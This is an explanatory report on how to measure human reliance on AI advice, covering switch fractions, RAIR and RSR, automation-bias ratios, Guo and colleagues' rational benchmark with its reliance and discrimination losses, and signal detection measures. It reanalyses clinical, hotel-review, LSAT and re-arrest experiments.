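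The two rates can also move in opposite directions, as in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. In that experiment, 46 lay participants decided whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two AI models. One model was trained on data in which dengue was heavily over-represented. Both models were right on half of the cases shown. With the balanced model, average RAIR was 55 percent and RSR 58 percent. With the skewed model, RAIR fell to 12 percent while RSR rose to 75 percent.

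Participants using the skewed model adopted correct advice 12 percent of the time and kept their own correct answers 75 percent of the time, a sum of 87 percent. RSR alone would have made the model seem to improve people's resistance to wrong advice, but there is no sign that they had learned when to believe it. In the 25 percent of cases where participants abandoned a correct answer, some may have switched to the third disease instead of the AI's choice.

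A single combined score causes a similar problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against treating the higher overall score as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

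### Ratios in place of shares

The dominance view uses the same counts as RAIR and RSR but turns them into odds ratios:

automation bias = [n₁₀₀ / (*N* − n₁₀₀)] ÷ [n₁₀₁ / (*N* − n₁₀₁)]

self-anchoring bias = [n₀₁₀ / (*N* − n₀₁₀)] ÷ [n₀₁₁ / (*N* − n₀₁₁)]

An automation bias above 1 means that people gave up correct answers after wrong advice more often than they kept them. A self-anchoring bias above 1 means that people kept wrong answers after correct advice more often than they gave them up. For the wrist doctor, automation bias is 9.3 and self-anchoring bias is 0.09. An automation bias of 1 corresponds to an RSR of 50 percent, because n₁₀₀ and n₁₀₁ are then equal. Campagner and colleagues mistakenly equate it with an RSR of zero, at which the ratio is infinite.

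Campagner and colleagues applied these ratios to four medical experiments and found patterns that the agreement fraction doesn't show. In one experiment, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in 120 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Their final answers matched the AI's in 71 percent of cases, but most of that agreement existed before they saw the AI's answer, and they changed their minds in only 6 percent of cases. Their self-anchoring bias was 6.94. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about six times as often as they took the AI's. Their automation bias was only 0.02, so wrong advice hardly ever misled them.

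Campagner and colleagues prefer the ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because *N* includes every episode, which they say can make the estimates more certain. This advantage is doubtful. The wrist doctor's automation bias depends almost entirely on how 40 X-rays divided into 36 and 4. Adding thousands of easy X-rays on which everyone agrees would increase *N* but provide no more evidence about how the doctor responds to wrong advice.

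One measure of appropriate reliance is meant to recover some information from the episodes that RAIR and RSR leave out. It credits a person whose confidence rises when the person and the AI are both right, or falls when both are wrong. It therefore captures some of the AI's effect on people who already agreed with it, but it requires a confidence rating before and after every recommendation.

### One study, many rates

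An experiment with practising clinicians shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear, nose and throat clinicians to diagnose 100 images taken inside the ear. Three were professors and ten were residents (doctors still in specialist training). For the main diagnosis, they chose between chronic otitis media (a perforated eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) and neither. They first diagnosed every image alone. Three months later they saw the images again, in a new order, with the AI's diagnosis. The reference answer was the diagnosis that two experienced specialists had independently agreed on. The clinicians typically took three seconds per image in both sessions, so the results describe quick judgements of still pictures.

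In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, a switch fraction of 79 percent. Their final diagnosis was correct in 379 of the 395 cases where they switched and 33 of the 104 where they didn't, so their accuracy after initial disagreement was 412 out of 499, or 83 percent.

Yi and colleagues do not report RAIR or RSR, but their table of responses is detailed enough to estimate both closely. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images. Assuming all 13 clinicians saw the same output, it gave 5 × 13 = 65 wrong recommendations.

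RSR is the share of correct first diagnoses that clinicians kept when the AI's advice was wrong. Yi and colleagues report that 13 correct diagnoses became incorrect after wrong advice. In 33 other cases, clinicians rejected the AI's answer and ended with the right one, so the AI must have been wrong. In most of these, the clinician had been right from the start. But clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses, and only 379 of them by accepting the AI's answer. In the other five, the clinician and the AI had both been wrong before the clinician found the right answer. Any number of these five may be among the 33 rejections, so clinicians kept between 28 and 33 correct diagnoses after wrong advice. RSR is therefore between 28/41 and 33/46, or 68 to 72 percent.

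The denominator of RAIR is the number of wrong first diagnoses that were followed by correct advice. The clinicians' first diagnoses were wrong 467 times (384 later corrected and 83 not). Of the AI's 65 wrong recommendations, 41 to 46 came after a correct first diagnosis, so the other 19 to 24 came after a wrong one. Subtracting these from 467 leaves 443 to 448 wrong diagnoses followed by correct advice. The clinicians adopted that advice 379 times, so RAIR was 85 to 86 percent.

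The two rates add up to over 150 percent, far above the sums in the hotel-review experiment. Correct advice changed these clinicians' minds much more often than wrong advice did.

How often the clinicians accepted *wrong* advice depends on the denominator. After an initial disagreement, they accepted 16 wrong recommendations (395 − 379). In another 9 to 14 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis was the same mistake as the AI's. Nine of these stayed wrong, presumably because the clinician usually repeated the mistake, so the clinicians may have accepted as many as 25 wrong recommendations in total.

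| Wrong recommendations accepted, as a share of | Count | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong recommendations | 16–25 of 65 | 25–38% |
| Wrong recommendations that differed from the first diagnosis | 16 of 51–56 | 29–31% |
| Recommendations accepted after initial disagreement | 16 of 395 | 4% |
| All accepted recommendations | 16–25 of about 1,150–1,160 | 1–2% |

Only the top row is the accepted-incorrect rate as this report defines it. It measures how often the AI's errors end up in the final diagnosis, including those the clinician would have made anyway. The next row better measures how well clinicians resist wrong advice that contradicts them. The two bottom rows instead measure how often a clinician who accepts the AI's answer is making a mistake. They are low largely because this AI was seldom wrong.

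Raees and Papangelis list another version of over-reliance, which divides the number of correct first diagnoses that became incorrect because of the AI by *all* initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. That gives at most 13 out of 499, or 2.6 percent. Dividing the same 13 cases by the 41 to 46 correct diagnoses that met wrong advice gives 28 to 32 percent. A reported over-reliance of 3 percent is therefore hard to interpret without the denominator.

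Rejections have the same ambiguity. The clinicians kept about 70 percent of their correct diagnoses when the AI's advice was wrong, yet 68 percent of their rejections left them with a wrong diagnosis. This is because the AI was right in about nine out of ten disagreements, so most of the advice they rejected was correct.

The switch fraction can also exaggerate differences between groups. The professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66 percent of disagreements and the residents in 82 percent. But the professors had more reason to reject it, because the AI was wrong in about one in five of their disagreements, compared with fewer than one in ten of the residents'. The same arithmetic puts RAIR at 77 to 79 percent for the professors and about 86 percent for the residents, roughly half the gap in the switch fractions.

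### Which reversals came from the AI?

After seeing the AI's diagnoses, the clinicians got 46 images wrong that they had originally got right. But in 33 of these cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 errors mainly to the variation expected when the same person reads the same image twice, three months apart.

Clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis in 33 of 787 to 792 cases (4.2 percent) when the AI agreed with it, and in 13 of 41 to 46 cases (28 to 32 percent) when the AI contradicted it. If the 4.2 percent were ordinary retest variation and applied equally to both groups, it would explain only about two of the 13 reversals.

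It probably explains more than that. The images the AI got wrong may also have been hard for people, making their answers less consistent, and seeing the AI agree may have kept some clinicians from changing their answers. So 13 is the most that wrong advice can have caused, and the true number could be well below 11. Clinicians would also have made some of the 379 corrections on a second reading without any AI.

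Separating the two kinds of reversal also changes how to interpret the professors' loss of 15 correct diagnoses. Yi and colleagues noticed that professors had changed some correct diagnoses of "neither" to a disease after seeing the AI's output, and suggest that the output may sway even experienced clinicians. But according to their figures, the AI could have contradicted the professor in only one or two reversals.

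To see why, let *d* be the number of correct first diagnoses that the professors abandoned after wrong advice. They kept another 11 despite wrong advice, so the remaining 4 − *d* of the 15 wrong recommendations followed wrong first diagnoses. The professors made 64 wrong first diagnoses in all, so the other 60 + *d* were followed by correct advice. That makes 71 + 2*d* disagreements in which either the first diagnosis or the recommendation was correct. There were only 76 disagreements, so *d* can't be more than 2. It can't be zero either, because both would then have to be wrong in all five remaining disagreements, and there would be only four cases in which both were wrong.

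In at least 13 of the 15 reversals, the AI had displayed the correct diagnosis that the professor then abandoned. Its main diagnosis can't have misled these professors, though its findings about other conditions in the same ear might have misled some of them. A count of correct diagnoses lost "after AI support" would have included all 15 reversals as harm from following the AI.

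## How is the gap between observed and warranted reliance calculated?

The switch fraction, RAIR and RSR describe what people did when they disagreed with an AI, but they don't provide a target. To calculate the reliance gap, a researcher also has to work out how well someone would have done on the same cases if they had made the best possible use of the available information. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman show how to compute this expected-performance standard.

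Suppose that dermatologists judge whether moles in photographs are harmless or suspicious, then see an AI's verdict and make a final decision. In 100 cases, their first judgement differs from the AI's. Sixty of these photographs are sharp and 40 are blurred, which anyone can see at a glance.

| | Sharp (60) | Blurred (40) | All (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 48 (80%) | 12 (30%) | 60 |
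| Dermatologist right | 12 (20%) | 28 (70%) | 40 |

There are only two possible answers, so whenever the AI is wrong in a disagreement, the dermatologist is right. All errors count equally.

### The target

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as how often people follow the AI when they initially disagree with it. When the same person makes the initial and final judgements, this equals the switch fraction. Suppose the dermatologists switch to the AI's answer in 60 of the 100 disagreements. Their reliance level is then 60 percent.

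The warranted level is how often an idealised decision-maker would rely on the AI. This person sees the case and the answers from the AI and the dermatologist, knows how often each is right on cases of that kind, and chooses the answer with the better expected score. In this example, they would follow the AI on every sharp photograph and the dermatologist on every blurred one, so the warranted level is 60 percent, the same as the observed level. The gap is therefore zero, and by this measure the dermatologists neither over-rely nor under-rely on the AI.

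But suppose they follow the AI on 60 percent of the sharp photographs and 60 percent of the blurred ones, as if they hadn't noticed the blur. They get 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 12 = 33.6 of the sharp photographs right and 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 28 = 18.4 of the blurred ones. The total is 52, fewer than the 60 they would get right by following the AI every time.

Guo and colleagues compare scores as well as rates. S is the score for an answer, and *v* is the available information (the case and both answers).

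| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational baseline, R₀ | The better of always following the AI and always following the person | max(60, 40) = 60 |
| Rational benchmark, R | The average score from choosing the adviser with the higher expected S for each *v* | 48 + 28 = 76 |
| Value of complementation, Δ | R − R₀ | 16 |
| Observed performance, B | The score of the decisions people made | 52 |

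The scores here cover only cases where the person and the AI disagree. Cases where they agree would add the same number to every row, as long as people keep the shared answer, so subtracting one score from another cancels them out. The score S can also weight errors unequally, as the wrist example did with missed fractures.

The 16 extra right answers all come from knowing which photographs are blurred. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining two judgements using only each party's overall accuracy generally can't beat both parties.

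### Splitting the loss in two

The dermatologists got 52 right where 76 were attainable. They could have lost those 24 answers by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the idealised decision-maker would have done if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. They call this score the mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rᵐ. It gives two losses:

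reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

At a reliance level of 60 percent, the idealised decision-maker follows the AI on all the sharp photographs and still gets 76 right. The dermatologists' reliance loss is therefore zero and their discrimination loss is 24/16, or 150 percent. A total loss above 100 percent means that they gained none of the benefit of combining the two judgements and did worse than the baseline.

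Other ways of following the AI divide the loss differently. The table gives the losses in right answers, before division by Δ.

| When the dermatologists follow the AI | Reliance level | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Incorrect recommendations accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sharp photographs, no blurred ones | 60% | 76 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 40 |
| 60% of each kind | 60% | 52 | 0 | 24 | 24 of 40 |
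| 90% of each kind | 90% | 58 | 12 | 6 | 36 of 40 |
| All sharp photographs, 30 blurred ones | 90% | 64 | 12 | 0 | 33 of 40 |
| Always | 100% | 60 | 16 | 0 | 40 of 40 |
| Never | 0% | 40 | 36 | 0 | 0 of 40 |

Dermatologists who ignore the blur would get 58 answers right instead of 52 if they raised their reliance from 60 to 90 percent, even though this moves them away from the warranted level. Their reliance loss grows by 12, but their discrimination loss shrinks by 18. A manager who saw only the two rates would tell them to stay at 60 percent, which is good advice only for people who can pick the right 60 percent of cases. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, measures to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

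### Warranted reliance includes some errors

Under the best policy in the table, the dermatologists still accept 12 of the AI's 40 incorrect recommendations, or 30 percent. These 12 are the AI's errors on sharp photographs, where nothing in the image indicated a mistake. To avoid them, the dermatologists would have to reject the AI's recommendations on all the sharp photographs, giving up 48 right answers to gain 12. Zero is therefore the wrong target for the accepted-incorrect rate, and the only policy in the table that reaches it has the lowest score.

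Accepting fewer incorrect recommendations isn't always an improvement. Dermatologists who follow the AI on 60 percent of the sharp photographs and 60 percent of the blurred ones accept 24 incorrect recommendations. Those who follow it on all the sharp photographs and 30 of the blurred ones accept 33, but they get 12 more cases right.

The dermatologists accepted 24 incorrect recommendations, but the best policy would also have accepted 12 of them, so it is fairer to count only the other 12 as avoidable. They also rejected 24 correct recommendations, 12 more than the best policy would have. These 12 extra rejections and the 12 avoidable acceptances account for all 24 lost answers.

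The warranted accepted-incorrect rate varies a lot between tools and users. It is 30 percent here, but it was 100 percent for the emergency doctor with the wrist X-rays, whose best policy was to follow the tool every time.

### Estimating the scores from records

The example gave the AI's accuracy on each kind of case, but a researcher has to estimate it. Guo and colleagues show how to do this with an imagined experiment in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. This gives 4,000 observations. The calculation has five steps.

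1. Score all the first judgements and all the AI's recommendations. The higher average is the baseline.
2. Sort the observations into groups with the same information. In each group, choose whichever adviser did better on average. The average score of these choices is the benchmark.
3. Score the final decisions that people made.
4. For each participant, rank the cases by the AI's expected advantage over the person. Starting from the top, follow the AI in as many cases as the participant did. The resulting average is the mis-reliant benchmark.
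5. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data, a technique called bootstrapping, to see how much the results vary.

In the fourth step, Guo and colleagues' pseudocode ranks *all* of a participant's cases, even though the reliance level covers only disagreements. When the person and the AI agree, the AI's advantage is zero, so these cases rank above the disagreements in which following the AI is a mistake. Suppose the clinic's records also held 100 agreements. For dermatologists who follow the AI 90 times, the printed procedure would assign the AI to the 60 sharp photographs and then to 30 agreements, where it makes no difference, giving a reliance loss of zero instead of 12. Ranking only the disagreements avoids this problem. If the code behind the published results follows the pseudocode, those results underestimate the reliance loss wherever people over-relied.

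The second step is harder because it needs several observations with the same information. If the information includes a photograph or a page of text, each case may be unique, so every group contains one case and the "expected" best choice is the one that turned out to be right. With the 100 photographs in separate groups, the idealised decision-maker would get all 100 right and accept no incorrect recommendations. The calculation would again compare people with someone who knew the answers, which is the outcome standard. This is an extreme form of overfitting, in which an estimate reflects chance features of a particular dataset as well as its general patterns.

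Guo and colleagues treat this overfitted score as an upper bound on the benchmark. For a lower bound, they use an algorithm to sort similar cases into a limited number of clusters, then choose the better adviser for each cluster. Useful distinctions are lost if there are too few clusters. For example, putting all 100 photographs in one cluster would give a benchmark of 60, no better than the baseline. But using too many clusters leads to overfitting again, so they choose the clusters on one part of the data, check the score on another part, and look for a number of clusters at which the two scores are still close.

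The choice of bound can make the same people look better or worse, depending on whether the loss is reported as a count or a ratio. With the overfitted benchmark of 100, the dermatologists lose 48 right answers instead of 24, and the entire increase is discrimination loss. But the value of complementation also rises, from 16 to 40, so the loss as a share of it falls from 150 to 120 percent. It is safer to report the number of lost answers along with the ratio. The ratio can become enormous when the AI is so much better than the person that the benchmark barely exceeds the baseline, because the denominator is then tiny.

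Bootstrapping doesn't correct the overfitting, since every resample comes from the same data. It also gives a range that is too narrow if it treats 4,000 observations as independent when they come from only 200 people, who may each consistently follow or ignore the AI. Resampling whole participants would handle this better.

### Hotel reviews, law school questions and re-arrests

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments, mainly with the overfitted benchmark. They repeated each analysis with clusters and report that their conclusions held.

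The first is from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people paid to invent them. Unaided, they were right 51.1 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Different groups saw different amounts of information about the AI's answer.

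| What the group saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI was 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that stronger assistance improves performance but somewhat reduces human agency. They also found that it increases "trust", by which they meant the share of the AI's verdicts that people followed. Guo and colleagues point out that the baseline of always following the AI beat every one of these groups. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline because the unaided workers had so little to contribute. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than apart.

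With the heatmap, people followed 78.7 percent of the AI's verdicts, but this includes cases where they would have reached the same verdict on their own. If their unaided judgements were independent of the AI's errors, they would have agreed with the AI on about 51 percent of the reviews anyway. Assuming that people kept the answers they shared with the AI, they followed it in only about 57 percent of disagreements, when they should have followed it in nearly all of them. Someone who followed the AI at that rate but couldn't recognise its mistakes would score 71.5 percent, close to the 72.5 percent that people achieved.

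Guo and colleagues also find that the accuracy statement led to a lower discrimination loss than the heatmap, with a similar reliance loss. They suggest that knowing the AI's accuracy helped people tell when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. But the difference they are explaining is only 2.1 points. Each group made 1,600 judgements, so the difference has a standard error of at least 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

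The second reanalysis changed the original interpretation more than the first did. The original study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. One task used 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. The AI got 65 percent right and unaided people about 67 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, but adding explanations of the answer did not significantly improve accuracy further. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations encouraged blind trust.

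Guo and colleagues agree that the LSAT teams beat the baseline and that people followed the AI more than was warranted. But they find that this excess reliance lowered performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, because people followed the AI on the wrong questions, and even the successful teams achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. If this is right, telling people to trust the AI less would hardly help. People would need explanations that show where the AI tends to fail, whereas most explanations describe how it reached its answer.

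The evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than it looks. The AI was wrong on only seven of the 20 questions, so any finding about how people handle its errors rests on those seven. The overfitted benchmark lets the idealised decision-maker use hindsight about them, which inflates discrimination loss, and ranking the agreements along with the disagreements would shrink reliance loss. Both errors would favour the conclusion that Guo and colleagues reached. The clustered analysis still found discrimination loss to be larger than reliance loss, which is some reassurance about the overfitting but not about the ranking.

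In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 crowdworkers to estimate the probability that offenders in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years, and to predict separately whether they would be. One group saw the AI's risk estimate together with each offender's description. The other group answered before seeing the estimate and could then revise their answers. If people anchor on the first number they see, the first group's final predictions should have been closer to the AI's.

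Fogliato and colleagues found no sign of this. The two groups' yes-or-no predictions were 57.4 and 57.6 percent accurate and matched the AI's equally often. People who had answered first actually gave probability estimates closer to the AI's, differing by 13.3 points on average, compared with 16.1 for the other group.

Guo and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the groups were alike. The baseline and the benchmark were slightly higher for the group that saw the AI's estimate at once, so with equal accuracy this group did relatively worse. They also report that people who answered before seeing the estimate had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. But they write of the clustered analysis that showing the estimate at once "can improve the reliance loss", which seems to be the opposite. This may be a wording error, since they also say that the clustered results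 support their main ones.

There is also little reason to prefer the new interpretation. Both groups used the same AI, and the researchers assigned people to them at random, so the difference in baselines probably comes from which offenders each group happened to see. Both groups were also more than eight points less accurate than the AI alone, which was about 66 percent accurate, and that shortfall matters more than any difference between the groups.

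### When nobody recorded a first judgement

The reliance level depends on the person's own answer before seeing the AI's, but most participants in these three experiments never gave one. Lai and Tan tested different people with and without the AI. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's answer from the start. In the re-arrest experiment, only one of the two groups answered before seeing the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the "human recommendation" as a draw from the distribution of human answers to the same case.

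This substitute can make people appear to rely on the AI when they don't. Suppose that 60 percent of unaided people give the same answer to a question as the AI, and that showing people the AI's answer has no effect on them. Then 60 percent of the people who see it will also give that answer. If we pair each person who saw the AI's answer with a random unaided person, and keep only the pairs in which the unaided person disagreed with the AI, 60 percent of the people who saw its answer in those pairs will still match it. Measured reliance would be 60 percent, even though nobody relied on the AI.

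This problem affects the total loss less, because observed performance depends only on final decisions and the benchmark needs only a good sample of unaided answers. But the split into reliance loss and discrimination loss uses the reliance level directly. The LSAT diagnosis depends on this split, and so does the comparison of the two re-arrest groups, one of which had no first judgements of its own. There are several ways to obtain or approximate an unaided judgement, each with its own drawbacks.

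### When people choose a third answer

Guo and colleagues let the idealised decision-maker choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that if a question has more than two possible answers, a team may choose one that neither the person nor the AI proposed. The LSAT questions had four possible answers, so a participant who was initially wrong could reject a wrong recommendation, think again and reach the right answer, doing better than the supposed upper limit.

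People can reject both their own initial answer and the AI's, even when there are only two possible answers. In the re-arrest experiment, participants changed 10.2 percent of their yes-or-no predictions after seeing the risk estimate, but their agreement with the AI rose only from 61.7 to 65.4 percent. So about 7 percent of the predictions must have switched to the AI's answer, and about 3 percent must have switched away from an answer that the participant and the AI had shared. The idealised decision-maker has no choice to make when the two answers are the same, so any net harm from these reversals is counted as discrimination loss, even though it doesn't come from choosing wrongly between the person and the AI.

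Part of the explanation may be that participants saw a probability rather than a yes-or-no recommendation. The researchers converted the probability into a "yes" if it was above 50 percent. But when participants' own estimate of the risk was between 40 and 49 percent, they still predicted a re-arrest 44 percent of the time. Someone who fully accepted the AI's estimate of 45 percent and then answered "yes" would therefore count as rejecting its recommendation.

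When answers are probabilities, a compromise can be better than either the person's answer or the AI's. Suppose a person puts the risk at 20 percent, the AI puts it at 60 percent, and 40 percent of such offenders are re-arrested. Guo and colleagues score a probability *a* as 1 − (*a* − θ)², where θ is 1 if the offender is re-arrested and 0 otherwise. On average, 20 and 60 percent both score 0.72, while 40 percent scores 0.76. A person who answers halfway between the two therefore outscores a benchmark that allows only a choice between them. This is a serious limitation for risk scores, because people commonly compromise. Participants in the re-arrest experiment moved, on average, 37 percent of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their binary choice may not suit continuous answers and leave the extension to later work.

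### A benchmark that people may be unable to reach

The idealised decision-maker knows how often the AI is right on each kind of case, but real people often can't find this out. In the hotel-review experiment, the experimenters never told some groups that the AI was 87 percent accurate. By the benchmark, these groups should have followed the AI almost every time, but their caution was more reasonable given what they could have known. Part of their loss came from not having this information. The LSAT participants learned whether they were right after every question, so they had at least some chance to discover where the AI failed.

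Such benchmarks describe an ideal, as researchers who use them generally acknowledge. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists this as a limitation of its method, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which defines the value of a recommendation by its optimal use, notes that people may misinterpret it or give it the wrong weight. The distance to the benchmark therefore measures how much improvement the information would allow, not whether training or a better display would close the gap.

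Part of the gap may nonetheless be easy to close. The dermatologists could go from 52 to 60 right answers by always following the AI, which takes no skill. Only the remaining 16 require them to notice the blur and know what it means. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives figures for a similar split in an experiment with videos of faces. The AI's predictions carried about 65 percent of the value an ideal user could extract from all the available information, unaided people's decisions about 15 percent, and the decisions of people with AI about 30 percent. People with AI were missing 70 percentage points, 35 of which they could have gained just by copying the AI. Nobody in the experiment showed that people could gain the other 35.

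A comparison with something real people have done avoids this uncertainty. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They simulated this procedure with human and AI judgements from ten datasets, including the hotel reviews and re-arrest predictions. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

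On average, the AI disagreed with the first person in 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People who received advice adopted it 34 percent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. That gives about 18 right answers in the 34 disagreements. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right and against it 47 percent of the time when it was wrong, which gives 21 right answers.

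Always following the AI would also give 21, so on these averages the second opinion did no better in disagreements, though the balance will differ between datasets. Berger and colleagues conclude that people rely too little on advice and don't distinguish well enough between good and bad advice. An organisation could recover the three lost answers per 100 cases without anyone learning to recognise the AI's errors. If it wants people to make every final decision, it will need a second person for 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

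## When can two accepted-incorrect rates be compared?

If people accept 20 percent of an AI's obvious errors and 70 percent of its subtle ones, the accepted-incorrect rate depends on which errors a tool makes. An obvious error might be a report that names the wrong eye. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study of AI-assisted record-keeping in ophthalmology, gives an example of a subtle error, in which a glaucoma patient who doesn't follow treatment reliably is given a six-month review but should come back after three months.

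| Errors made by the tool | Obvious errors accepted | Subtle errors accepted | Accepted-incorrect rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 obvious, 20 subtle | 16 | 14 | 30% |
| 20 obvious, 80 subtle | 4 | 56 | 60% |

A manager who saw only the last column would think one tool's users were twice as careless as the other's, although the two groups behave identically.

Improving a tool can also raise the rate. If developers remove all 80 obvious errors from the tool in the top row, its users will accept 14 errors instead of 30, but the rate will rise from 30 to 70 percent. This could happen often, since obvious errors are usually the easiest to find and fix.

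A difference between two rates is evidence about reliance only if the two sets of episodes are alike in everything that affects acceptance except the factor under study. If that factor is a new interface, for example, the old and new interfaces should show the same kinds of error to similar people in similar circumstances.

### What has to be alike

The AI's accuracy has to be the same for both rates, because people respond to the failures they have seen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on simple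 or complex diagrams made no significant difference. People who have often seen a tool fail may therefore accept fewer of its incorrect recommendations only because they accept fewer of its recommendations overall.

Two clinics that use the same tool can have different accepted-incorrect rates if the share of patients who are sick differs. Suppose the tool misses 10 percent of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy ones, and doctors at both clinics accept 60 percent of the false alarms but only 20 percent of the misses. In a clinic where 10 percent of patients are sick, 1,000 patients will produce 90 false alarms and 10 misses, and doctors will accept 56 of these 100 errors. In a clinic where half are sick, 1,000 patients will produce 50 of each, and doctors will accept 40 of the 100.

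Harder cases can raise or lower acceptance. People who struggle with a case may rely on the AI more. But in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted recommendations less on cases they found harder to diagnose.

Skill doesn't have a simple effect either. In the ear-image experiment by Yi and colleagues, professors were the most likely to reject advice they disagreed with, but senior residents accepted slightly more of it than junior residents did (84 percent versus 80 percent). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams' skill at answering questions did not predict their skill at using AI.

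People's opinion of their own skill can also affect the comparison. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every personal-finance decision with one that gave advice of the same quality but withheld it on some decisions, chosen at random. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the rest, and tended to make other people less likely to accept it. Either system could therefore have the higher accepted-incorrect rate, depending on who took part.

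Incentives also change how much people rely on AI advice. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where most of the AI's advice was wrong, people relied on it less and overrode it more often when they earned money for accuracy. Unpaid volunteers and doctors who could be sued may therefore have different accepted-incorrect rates.

Berger and colleagues point out that time pressure can make people default to the AI's suggestion. The clinicians in the ear-image experiment typically spent three seconds on an image, whereas some laboratory experiments require participants to look at each case for much longer.

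Finally, timing can affect acceptance. People who commit to an answer before they see the advice may treat it differently from people who see it at once. Acceptance can also drift over a long session. Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-described experts accepted less advice as they went on, even though all of it was appropriate. An audit of a tool's first week may therefore not be comparable with an audit of its tenth.

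### Discrimination and willingness to accept

An accepted-incorrect rate measures only how people respond when the AI is wrong, so even under matched conditions, comparing two rates can miss the main difference between two kinds of assistance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared showing people the AI's two leading answers with helping them on parts of the question without revealing its answer. The study used 122 questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers were 25.1 percentage points more accurate on the questions it got right, but there was no significant difference on the questions it got wrong.

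Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how people tell two kinds of thing apart, uses both halves of the evidence. Let *H* be the share of correct recommendations that people accept and *F* the share of incorrect ones, which is the accepted-incorrect rate. Berger and colleagues calculate two measures from them:

discrimination: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

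The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1. The theory assumes that each recommendation seems more or less convincing, that correct ones seem more convincing on average, and that people accept any recommendation above some threshold. Discrimination is the difference between how convincing correct and incorrect recommendations seem on average, in standard deviations. It is zero if people accept both equally often. Response bias describes the threshold, and is negative if people tend to accept recommendations and positive if they tend to refuse them.

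For example, in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted an average of 34 percent of correct advice and 20 percent of incorrect advice after a disagreement. These rates give a *d′* of 0.43, which indicates poor discrimination, and a *c* of 0.63, which indicates a clear reluctance to take advice.

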